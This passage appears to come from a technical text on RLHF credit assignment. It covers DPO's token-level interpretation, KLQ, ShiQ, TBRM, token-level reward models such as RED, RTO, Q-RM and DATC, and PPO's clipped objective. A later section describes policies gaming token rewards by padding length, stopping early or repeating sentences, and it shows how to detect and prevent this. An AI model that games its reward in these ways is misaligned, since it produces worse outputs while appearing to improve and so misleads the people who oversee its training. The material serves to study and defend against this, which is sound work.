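where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The original derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss token by token. Under the identity, a response's score is the sum of its log-ratios plus V*(x), and V*(x) cancels because both responses start from the same prompt. For "red red" against "blue blue", the gap is 0.380 + 0.620 = 1, which gives the 73% preference that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to a score gap of 1.

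"From r to Q*" concludes that DPO learns a Q-function even though nobody scores individual tokens. More generally, it claims that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. If each token's reward is its log-ratio, β log(π_θ/π_ref), then V* is 0 everywhere and π_θ is the optimal policy. The paper also proves that any token-level reward can be rewritten in this form without changing the optimal policy or the preferences between complete responses.

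This claim is true even of a badly trained model. The log-ratios are advantages for the intended reward only if the model is optimal for that reward.

Suppose the training data compare only "red red" with "blue blue". A model could start with red 73.1% of the time and leave the second token's probabilities unchanged. Its log-ratios would be 0.380 for a red first token, −0.620 for a blue one and 0 for every second token. The gap between the two responses would again be 1, so the DPO loss would be the same as for the best policy. The first token would get all the credit, although the score depends only on the second. The model's expected score would be 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the best policy.

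Comparisons covering all four responses would rule this model out. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so token-level credit depends on how well the network generalizes from them.

Log-ratios are also a poor guide to advantages early in training. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so every log-ratio is 0, but the advantages of the two possible first tokens under that policy are +0.3 and −0.3. They differ because DPO's log-ratios measure how far the policy has already moved from π_ref, while PPO's advantages estimate how the current policy should change.

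The evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The log-ratios identified both errors and stayed similar for most other tokens. This is encouraging, but a handful of examples can't show how often DPO does this, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

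They also tested the theory with beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses and extends each one. If the trained policy is optimal, searching for likely text is equivalent to searching with a reward and a value function. With GPT-4 judging summaries for 256 test prompts, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With even more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, probably because the deeper search exploited errors in the learned reward.

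The identity helps explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The log-ratio's average over the reference policy's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative once the policies differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the ones it generates. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a token is bad. Some developers nevertheless use DPO log-ratios as token-level rewards for PPO.

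### Where the value comes from

DPO can ignore V*(x) because it compares two responses to the same prompt. A method that learns from individual scored responses needs an estimate of V*(x). KLQ, the method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), trains a critic to provide one. ShiQ and trajectory Bellman residual minimization (TBRM) instead read the value from the language model's own output.

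| Method | Source of the value | Critic? | Token-level rewards? | Importance ratios? | Responses in the language-model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cancels between two responses | No | No | No | Recorded pairs |
| KLQ | Value head | Yes | Not required | No | From the current policy |
| ShiQ | The model's logits | No | Optional | No | Recorded |
| TBRM | The model's logits | No | Not required | No | From the current policy |

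All four need the reference model's probabilities during training.

### KLQ and its connection to PPO

KLQ adds a value head V_θ to the language model and defines

Q_θ(s, a) = β log( π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V_θ(s).

The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so pretraining carries over, although the value head starts from random weights. KLQ samples responses from the current policy and minimizes the squared error

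( Q_θ(s_t, a_t) − G_t )².

The target G_t is a λ-return. With γ = 1, it is

G_t = Q(s_t, a_t) + δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t).

The software computes the targets once per batch and keeps them fixed during the updates. The reward can be 0 until the last token. Brown and colleagues use λ = 0.95.

Substituting the definition of Q into δ_t gives

δ_t = r_t − β log( π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

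This is PPO's one-step residual with the KL charge included. G_t − Q(s_t, a_t) is therefore the GAE advantage Â_t, and the first update on a batch moves the parameters along

Â_t ( β ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ∇V_θ(s_t) ).

The first term is a policy-gradient step with PPO's advantages, and the second trains the critic. KLQ's first policy update is therefore essentially the same as PPO's, but the two methods limit later updates on the same batch differently. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, while KLQ's error shrinks as Q_θ approaches its target.

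At β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, an advantage of 0.3 means the log-ratio must rise by 6 to reach that target if the value head doesn't change. This would multiply the token's probability by about 400. By contrast, with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO's objective stops rewarding increases in the probability beyond 20%.

Brown and colleagues prove a broader equivalence using a parameter α, which multiplies the δ terms in the target. If KLQ minimizes its loss exactly at each iteration, the next policy also maximizes

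E under π_k of [ π(a | s) / π_k(a | s) ] Â(s, a) − b KL(π ‖ π_k) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_k is the previous policy and b = β(1 − α)/α. This is a modified form of PPO-penalty, a version of PPO that charges for moving away from the previous policy instead of clipping. The modification reverses the direction of that KL divergence. The critic's target also changes.

The proof therefore doesn't show that KLQ is equivalent to the clipped PPO that most developers use. It also assumes that every update reaches the exact minimum, which a few gradient steps on a large network won't reach. All the experiments use α = 1, which makes b equal to 0, so the matching objective has no penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

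With α = λ = β = 1, an exact version of KLQ would reach the best policy for the red-and-blue example in two iterations. The reference policy's Q-values for the first token are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first iteration raises the probability of starting with red from 0.5 to 0.646. It also brings the second token's probabilities to their best values. The second iteration recalculates the first token's Q-values under the improved policy, getting 0.865 and 0.295, and moves the probability of starting with red to its best value, 0.639. KLQ thus alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, even though it minimizes only one loss.

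Brown and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia to summarize Reddit posts and to respond in single-turn dialogue. Each run used 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four GPUs. KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO in the same time, though it sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. KLQ used settings that others had tuned for PPO, so more tuning might improve its results.

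GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every KL weight tested, on both tasks. But the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, with each pair shown in both orders, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% could be as high as 9 percentage points. Testing several KL weights on the same prompts reduces this uncertainty less than using new prompts each time would. The results are good evidence that KLQ works, but they only weakly support the claim that it works better than PPO.

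### ShiQ: putting the value in the logits

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits to probabilities. With ℓ(s, a) for the logits,

log π_θ(a | s) = ℓ(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s, a).

Adding 5 to every logit at one position raises v(s) by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model therefore has a spare number at every position, and ShiQ uses it to store the value:

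V(s) = β( v(s) − v_ref(s) ),

where v_ref is the same quantity for the reference model.

Subtracting v_ref matters because pretraining does not train the spare number to be a value. Suppose that β = 1, every reward is 0, and v_ref is 0 before a token and 2 after it. The reference policy is already optimal, but a Bellman loss on its raw logits would be (2 − 0)² = 4 for that token, so training would change the model unnecessarily. With the subtraction, the loss is 0 from the start.

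The full loss has one squared term for each position in the response:

Σ_t ( R − β log( π_θ(y_≥t | s_t) / π_ref(y_≥t | s_t) ) − β( v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ) )².

Here y_≥t is the response from token t onwards. For "red red" under the best policy, the term at the start is 1 − 0.380 − 0.620 = 0, and the term before the second token is 1 − 0.135 − 0.865 = 0.

This solves two problems with ordinary offline Q-learning. One is that a final score moves back only one token per update. In ShiQ, every term contains the score, so the first update reaches the whole response. (It doesn't reach all tokens equally. In a 500-token response, the last token's log-probability appears in 500 terms and the first token's in only one.)

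The other problem is that n-step targets are biased when the recorded tokens are worse than the ones a good policy would choose. ShiQ corrects for this with the log-ratios, so it needs no importance ratio. A poor token has a negative log-ratio under the best policy, and subtracting it cancels the token's effect on the score. However, the guarantee that minimizing the loss gives the best policy assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy could generate.

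*ShiQ* tests the claim about propensities in a small experiment with three actions, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. In one dataset, the best action makes up 5% of the examples and the worst 90%. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. ShiQ converged to the optimal policy without using the sampling probabilities.

The language-model experiments used Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B. On datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, ShiQ reached about the same reward as Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), which needs two scored responses per prompt. Both covered a wider range of rewards than DPO. On UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, DPO reached similar rewards but moved the model much further from the reference policy than the other two did.

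ShiQ learned less well without the v_ref term. A version that used only one-step targets failed to carry the final score back through the response. But on single-turn dialogue, keeping only the term for the start of the response worked about as well as the full loss, so the extra token-level terms seem to add little when the response gets only one score, at the end.

Q-values can help more when some rewards arrive before the final step. In a 5 × 5 grid world, *ShiQ* compares a single reward of 7 at the goal with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal. ShiQ, DPO and CoPG all learned to reach the goal when it held the only reward. When the reward was split, only ShiQ consistently collected both parts, because it could use the position of each one. ShiQ also outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG at calling software functions in BFCL-V3, where rewards arrived at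 each turn. That test set had only 40 examples, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

When a language model acts as an agent, a user or tool may respond to the same action in several ways, so the value after that action varies from one recorded conversation to the next. No model can then make every squared residual zero, and minimizing their average can bias the learned values. *ShiQ* acknowledges this limitation, which does not arise when the model gives only a single response to a prompt.

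### TBRM: one residual for the whole response

For each token, a Bellman residual is the difference between its Q-value and its target. TBRM adds up the residuals over a response before squaring. The intermediate values cancel, and the loss becomes

( v(x) + log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − R/β )².

The only reward in the formula is R, so one score per response is enough. The formula is close to the version of ShiQ that keeps only the starting position, but TBRM doesn't subtract v_ref. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.002, so a score of 1 contributes 500 to the residual, and leaving out v_ref probably makes little difference.

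When the residuals are summed, errors at different tokens can cancel. A model that credits the right token then gets the same loss as one that credits another token by the same amount, unless other responses reveal the difference. The DPO example with only two responses has the same weakness.

In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues sampled every response from the current policy and made one update per batch. The average gradient for the policy is then proportional to the ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. The learned value v(x) acts as a baseline, and every token in a response gets the same weight, as in GRPO. So although TBRM comes from a Bellman equation, in these experiments it closely resembled a simple policy-gradient method.

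Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math were trained on about 17,400 math problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The averages in the table are percentages across six math benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model | AIME 2024, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
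| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

TBRM's averages are about one percentage point higher than those of PPO and GRPO at the same number of responses. It did not beat them on every benchmark, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as consistently outperforming the baselines. PPO did better on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and GRPO did better on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench with the smaller one. Differences this small could easily change with another training run.

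The savings in compute are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO on the 7B model and took 22.5% less time per step, mainly because it had no critic to train. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, though its average score was about 1.3 points lower. When both used four responses, TBRM and GRPO needed similar resources.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that TBRM can learn a near-optimal policy from another policy's responses. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal Q-function and that the data cover the text that other policies might produce. Their bound on the remaining error scales with √(C/n), where n is the number of responses and C measures the worst mismatch between the data and any policy the model can represent.

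They emphasize that C depends on the mismatch at individual steps, not on the product of the mismatches along a response. For text, however, the last step's state contains all the earlier tokens, so the mismatches still multiply. Suppose the sampling policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 500 positions, and another policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The mismatch per token is only 1%, but C is at least 1.01^500, or about 145. To keep the same bound, the dataset would have to be about 145 times as large as with C = 1.

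Since the experiments used only fresh responses, they don't show how well TBRM copes with an old log.

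## Building a token-level reward model

PPO can train on one score per response, but scoring every token may help the policy learn faster. A team can have people or another model label the tokens directly, or it can derive token rewards from a model trained only to compare whole responses. The team has to be careful about how it adds these rewards, because some of them change the original goal instead of just speeding up learning towards it.

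### Labels from people and from edits

The most direct approach is to ask people which parts of a response are good. PRM800K, for example, contains human judgements of individual steps in math solutions. This is harder for summaries and conversations. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging a single step in such text, while people can compare complete responses fairly easily. The paper also mentions projects that ask a stronger language model for the labels, which are often just +1 or −1.

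Labels can also come from a corrected version of the response. A person or a model fixes the response with as few changes as possible, and software compares the two versions. Tokens that the edit removed get a negative reward, tokens that it added get a positive one, and the rest get zero.

Penalizing the tokens an editor changes assumes that mistakes are local and have one obvious fix. Suppose a model writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, on the east coast." Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" corrects the first half but makes the second half false, since Canberra is inland. The editor therefore has to delete "on the east coast" too, and those tokens get a negative reward even though they were true of Sydney. A reward of zero is also ambiguous, because the token could be harmless or the whole answer could depend on it.

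### RED: paying for changes in the score

RED, short for reward redistribution, needs no new labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take an ordinary reward model and use it to score every partial response. Each token's reward is the change in the score when that token arrives:

r̃_t = r(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y_<t),

where y_≤t is the response up to and including token t, and y_<t is the response before it. A reward model reads from left to right, so one pass over the response gives all the scores.

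Suppose the prompt is "Is the Moon a planet?" and the response is "No it orbits Earth". The scores in this table are invented.

| Token | Score after the token | RED reward |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.2 | – |
| No | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| it | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| orbits | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Earth | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| end of sequence | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The rewards add up to 0.8, which is the final score of 1.0 minus the prompt's score of 0.2. Ordinary PPO would give the last token 1.0 and the others nothing, apart from the KL penalties.

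RED assumes that a reward model's scores for unfinished text are meaningful, the same assumption that can cause trouble when a critic starts from a reward model. After "No", for example, the model may be scoring the word as a complete answer. Li and colleagues also offer a mixture of RED's rewards and the usual final reward, but RED's rewards alone worked well in most of their experiments.

### When extra rewards change the goal

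RED's rewards leave the best policy unchanged because they are an example of potential-based shaping, which Li and colleagues trace to work published in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the text so far, called the potential, and replace each reward with

r′_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

With γ = 1, the added terms sum to Φ(end) − Φ(x) over the whole response. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total reward of every response to the same prompt changes by −Φ(x), so the ranking of the responses and the best policy stay the same, with or without a KL penalty. For RED, Φ is the reward model's score for the partial response.

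Other token rewards can change the ranking of responses. In the red-and-blue example, a response scores 1 if its second token is red. If a faulty token-level reward model also adds 1.2 for every blue token, a response scores higher with a blue second token than with a red one.

| Response | Score | Token rewards | Total | Total after taking them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
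| red blue | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| blue red | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| blue blue | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The response with the highest total reward is now "blue blue", which has a score of 0. Training would raise the total reward while making the responses worse. This would happen with any reward above 1 per blue token. Subtracting all the token rewards from the last token's reward fixes this, as the last column shows. The policy still gets early feedback, but it can't increase its total reward by collecting rewards for blue tokens. This is also potential-based shaping, with the sum of the token rewards so far as the potential.

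Shaping has a close connection to the critic. Suppose PPO trains on RED's rewards with a critic that outputs W(s). Before the end of the response, the one-step residual is

Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + W(s_{t+1}) − W(s_t),

which is what ordinary PPO would compute with a critic that outputs W + Φ. The same is true at the last token. With γ = 1, RED is therefore equivalent to adding the reward model's partial scores to the critic's output. If the combined critic were exact, RED would make no difference to the advantages. It can help when the partial scores give an inexperienced critic a better starting point.

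Li and colleagues tested RED with three base models on question answering and summarization. The table compares RED with ordinary PPO, both using the same reward model. GPT-4's margin is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 judged the trained model's response better than the supervised fine-tuned model's, minus the percentage on which it judged the response worse.

| Task and base model | Reward score, PPO → RED | GPT-4's margin, PPO → RED |
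|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 → 3.48 | 2.0 → 39.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 3.97 → 5.63 | 12.5 → 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 → 4.50 | 6.5 → 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.218 → 0.222 | 15.0 → 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.88 → 1.99 | 59.5 → 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 → 1.67 | 31.0 → 44.0 |

RED raised the reward score in all six cases, but its margin in GPT-4's evaluations clearly improved in only three. The most worrying result is question answering with Llama 3, where the reward score rose a lot but GPT-4's evaluations showed almost no improvement. With potential-based shaping, the policy still optimizes the reward model's score, so shaping can't correct flaws in that score.

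Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, and RED still beat ordinary PPO. This fits the theory, because the noise left in the return from any token onwards comes only from earlier tokens, so it doesn't favor one choice of that token over another.

### RTO: rewards from a DPO-trained model

*DPO Meets PPO* proposes Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO and then uses its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO. If the DPO model were optimal, these log-ratios would be advantages. The reward for token t is

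r_t = β₁ log( π_dpo(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) − β₂ log( π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ),

and the last token also gets β₃ r(x, y), the weighted score from an ordinary reward model. The β₂ term is the usual KL charge.

Without the response-level score at the end, RTO with β₁ = β₂ would train the policy to match the DPO model. The two remaining terms combine into β log(π_dpo/π_θ), and the DPO model is the policy that maximizes its average. With a larger β₁, the policy would move further from the reference model in the same direction. The score therefore gives PPO a training signal beyond what DPO has already learned. *DPO Meets PPO* notes that the score also helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

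The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and used two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. The table shows win rates adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. All the versions except PPO use the DPO model's rewards.

| Method | How it pays the rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
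|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Response-level score at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | Token by token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| DDPO | All at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RS-PPO | Token by token, then taken back at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The gap between PPO and RTO doesn't isolate the benefit of token-level rewards. PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO used both a reward model with 1 billion parameters and the DPO model, so their rewards were based on different information about what makes a good response.

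The comparison between RTO and DDPO is much cleaner because every response gets the same total reward under both, and only the timing differs. Giving the reward token by token raised the win rates by 5.9 and 7.2 percentage points. RS-PPO uses the fix from the red-and-blue table, so its total reward is just the small reward model's score, and it did about as well as RTO.

These results bear on He and colleagues' suspicion that learned token-level rewards help mainly by adding information to the total. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from the timing of the rewards. This is compatible with their theorem, which concerns only the average update. *DPO Meets PPO* also reports that RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. But the benchmark results don't include ordinary PPO with the 1-billion-parameter reward model, so they don't show how much RS-PPO gains from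 shaping alone.

### Q-RM: a separate model for token values

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing text and scoring it are conflicting tasks for a DPO model, which has to do both. A model can be confident about a wrong token. In one of the paper's math examples, the DPO log-ratios gave large rewards to line breaks but not to important numbers in the solution.

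Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), is a network that never generates text. For each token a after the text s, it outputs a number Z(s, a). Training uses ordinary comparisons between complete responses and fits the formula

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β( Z̄(y_w) − Z̄(y_l) ) − m ),

where Z̄ is the average of Z over a response's tokens and m is a fixed margin. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.2 and m to 2, so the preferred response's average has to be 10 higher before the formula gives a probability of even 50%.

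This formula comes from the identity that relates log-probabilities to advantages. The exact version includes a sum over the vocabulary at every token. The derivation drops this sum by assuming that the best policy is nearly certain of each next token, and replaces some remaining terms with the constant m. Under these assumptions, Z differs from the optimal Q-value only by an amount that is the same for every token at a given position. But as with DPO, comparisons between whole responses don't determine how to divide the credit among the tokens.

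PPO trains the policy using the KL penalty and an advantage equal to Z(s, a) minus a critic's prediction of Z. It doesn't need GAE because Z is supposed to account for future reward already. Training also doesn't use a score for the complete response, so nothing corrects Z if it rewards the wrong tokens.

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of math problems, using 70-billion-parameter reward models. Their response-level reward model and Q-RM started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons. The table gives the percentage of problems the policy solved in one attempt. REINFORCE is the plain policy-gradient method, without PPO's clipping or critic.

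| Training method | Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 63.1 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| PPO | Response-level | 66.3 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 52.6 |
| REINFORCE | Response-level | 67.6 | 29.6 | 48.6 |
| REINFORCE | Q-RM | 72.1 | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per problem | Response-level | 69.0 | 31.5 | 50.3 |

On average, Q-RM outperforms the response-level model by 5.85 percentage points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. The reward models had the same data and starting point, so extra human information can't explain the difference.

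Another problem with the PPO comparison is its discount factor, γ = 0.9, which shrinks a final reward to about 0.5% of its size 50 tokens earlier. This probably handicapped the response-level model, since its only reward arrives at the end. Q-RM gives each token a value directly, so the discount hardly affects it. PPO with the response-level model barely beat supervised fine-tuning, while RLOO did much better with the same kind of reward. Q-RM's lead over RLOO, 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE, may be a fairer estimate of its benefit. Chen and colleagues also report that Q-RM converged 12 times faster than the response-level model on GSM8K, but that comparison used PPO too.

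Q-RM also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K's human step labels, 31.6% to 28.2% on MATH. The two models learned from different data, so the result doesn't show that token-level scores are better than step-level ones. On AlpacaEval 2, Q-RM with PPO beat the response-level model, 27.2% to 24.5%, but an older token-level method reached 28.9%.

A reward model's accuracy didn't predict the quality of the policy trained with it. On pairs of GSM8K responses, the response-level model and the DPO model identified the better response more often than Q-RM did, but Q-RM produced the best policy. Accuracy on pairs measures only whether the better response gets the higher total, so a model can score well even if it assigns most of the credit to line breaks. A developer choosing a token-level reward model should also test how it assigns rewards within a response, for example by altering one important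 fact and checking which rewards change.

### Scoring segments instead of tokens

Tokens are often fragments of words. Yin and colleagues give "Brit" and "cod" as examples from Llama 3.1's vocabulary. They argue that a reward model can't evaluate such a fragment without the text that follows, so they score short segments instead.

A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the fine-tuned model's next-token prediction exceeds a threshold, which is 1.75 in the main experiments. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the prediction. It is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The idea is that the rest of a phrase is usually easy to predict once it has begun.

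The reward model gives each segment one score and is trained so that the average score over a response fits ordinary human comparisons. During PPO, each token receives an equal share of its segment's reward. Using the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, Yin and colleagues compared segments with other units, training a separate reward model for each unit.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
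|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Response-level | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence-level | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment-level | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token-level | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segment-level, all paid at the end | 27.2% | 30.9% |
| Response-level, used to score segments | 14.4% | 11.1% |

The segment-level model did best, but most of its advantage disappeared when PPO gave the whole reward at the end of the response. Both versions used the same reward model, so this is further evidence that the timing of rewards matters. Smaller units weren't always better. Token-level rewards did worse than response-level ones on Arena-Hard here, but better when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B (26.0% against 18.7%). Segment-level rewards scored highest again, at 30.4%.

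Using the response-level model to score segments left the policy worse than before training, and its AlpacaEval responses shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. This doesn't necessarily count against RED, which also applies a response-level model to partial text, because RED uses changes in the score as rewards. Those changes add up to the overall change in score from the start of the response to the end. Yin and colleagues appear to have used the score itself as the reward for each segment. In the Moon example, that would give a total reward of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 4.1 to a response whose score is 1.0. If partial responses have negative scores, every extra segment lowers the total reward, so the policy can get a higher total by stopping early.

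### Reweighting tokens with the same rewards

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, keep RTO's rewards but divide each response into spans, cutting where the policy gave the next token a probability below 5%. They then give more weight to the spans with the highest PPO loss, so that training concentrates on difficult passages. They test two weighting rules, one using χ² divergence and the other KL divergence to limit how far the weights can move from equal.

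The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after training on 10,000 math problems.

| Method | Token rewards? | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 73.2 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| RTO | Yes | 73.2 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| χ² weighting | No | 77.4 | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| χ² weighting | Yes | 78.7 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| KL weighting | No | 77.0 | 15.8 | 25.8 |
| KL weighting | Yes | 77.3 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

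Plain RTO was no better than PPO on GSM8K and only slightly better on the other two tests. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it did much worse, scoring 60.6% against 68.6%, so its large lead on conversational benchmarks doesn't extend to every task. The weighting accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K, while token rewards made a bigger difference on MATH-500. The versions with token rewards also use the DPO model's score for the whole response, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding individual tokens from the effect of the added information. Jin and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

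Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, get token weights from the reward model without adding any rewards. Their method, DATC, starts with GRPO's advantage A for the response. It then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate d_t, how quickly the score would rise if the policy made token t more likely. A token's new advantage is A × w_t, with

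w_t = T exp(A d_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(A d_k / τ),

where T is the number of tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a four-token response has A = 1, τ = 1 and d values of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The weights are then about 1.55, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.57. If A were −1, the order would reverse, and the last token would get the strongest push downwards. The weights always average 1, and none can change the sign of the advantage.

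Training Qwen3-14B-Base with DATC instead of GRPO raised its win rate from 37.4% to 49.6% on AlpacaEval and from 28.5% to 39.3% on Arena-Hard. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the gains were about one percentage point on each benchmark, which is within the variation between runs.

Hu and colleagues also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response. Win rates fell to 32.6% and 27.0%, below those of GRPO, so the benefit depended on which tokens got which weights. The shuffled and original versions used the same reward model and the same set of weights, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of token-level credit. DATC's update can still be biased, because the weight depends on which token the policy chose, and Hu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a simplified model of a small update.

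In the same experiment, RED reached 13.2% on AlpacaEval and 22.3% on Arena-Hard, well below GRPO, possibly because GRPO has no critic to correct poor scores for partial responses. RED's gains with PPO may not carry over to methods without a critic.

### Signs that the policy is gaming token rewards

The clearest warning sign is that total token rewards rise while response-level scores stay flat. To see this, developers have to log the two separately and measure the response-level score on prompts the policy hasn't trained on. A checker or a separate judge is better than the training reward model for measuring that score, as the Llama 3 results for RED show.

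A policy can increase its total reward by writing longer responses if the average token reward is positive, or by stopping early if it is negative. This risk is especially high when the reward model learns from averages but PPO sums its outputs. Ten segments worth 0.5 each have a higher average than twenty worth 0.4, but a lower total (5 versus 8). Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the typical reward at each relative position in a response and dividing by the typical spread. Without this step, AlpacaEval responses grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%.

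Repetition can also be a sign of a problem with token-level rewards. During PPO training, one of Yin and colleagues' policies explained earthquakes and then repeated its last sentence about tectonic plates several times. Their segment-level model gave the repeats consistently low rewards, but a token-level model did not. Reading the responses with the highest token rewards is an easy way to find such cases.

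If a team only wants faster learning, it can subtract the total of the token rewards at the last token, as RS-PPO does. It must also do this for responses that hit the length limit, or the policy can keep its token rewards by never ending its response.

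## The clipped-ratio update

A token's advantage sets the direction of its update, but not how far the policy can safely move before it needs new responses. PPO and GRPO limit this movement by comparing each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that sampled it.

### Building the objective

To reuse responses from π_old, PPO multiplies each token's term in the policy gradient by its importance ratio,

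ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

The gradient becomes

E under π_old of Σ_t ρ_t Â_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

This corrects for the choice of each token but leaves out the ratios of the tokens before it. Since π_old stays fixed during the updates, ρ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) equals ∇ρ_t. The formula is therefore the gradient of a simpler quantity, known as the surrogate objective:

E under π_old of Σ_t ρ_t Â_t.

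Software usually computes the ratio by subtracting the two log-probabilities and taking the exponential of the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this avoids dividing by very small numbers.

At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The trouble starts with later updates on the same batch. If a red first token has an advantage of +0.3, the surrogate objective keeps rising until the probability of red reaches 1, even though the +0.3 was only an estimate for the old policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed this incentive by changing the objective to

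E under π_old of Σ_t min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ).

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps this rule but gives every token in response i the same group-relative advantage, A_i. For a group of N responses with lengths T_i, it maximizes the average of

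(1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL_{i,t} ],

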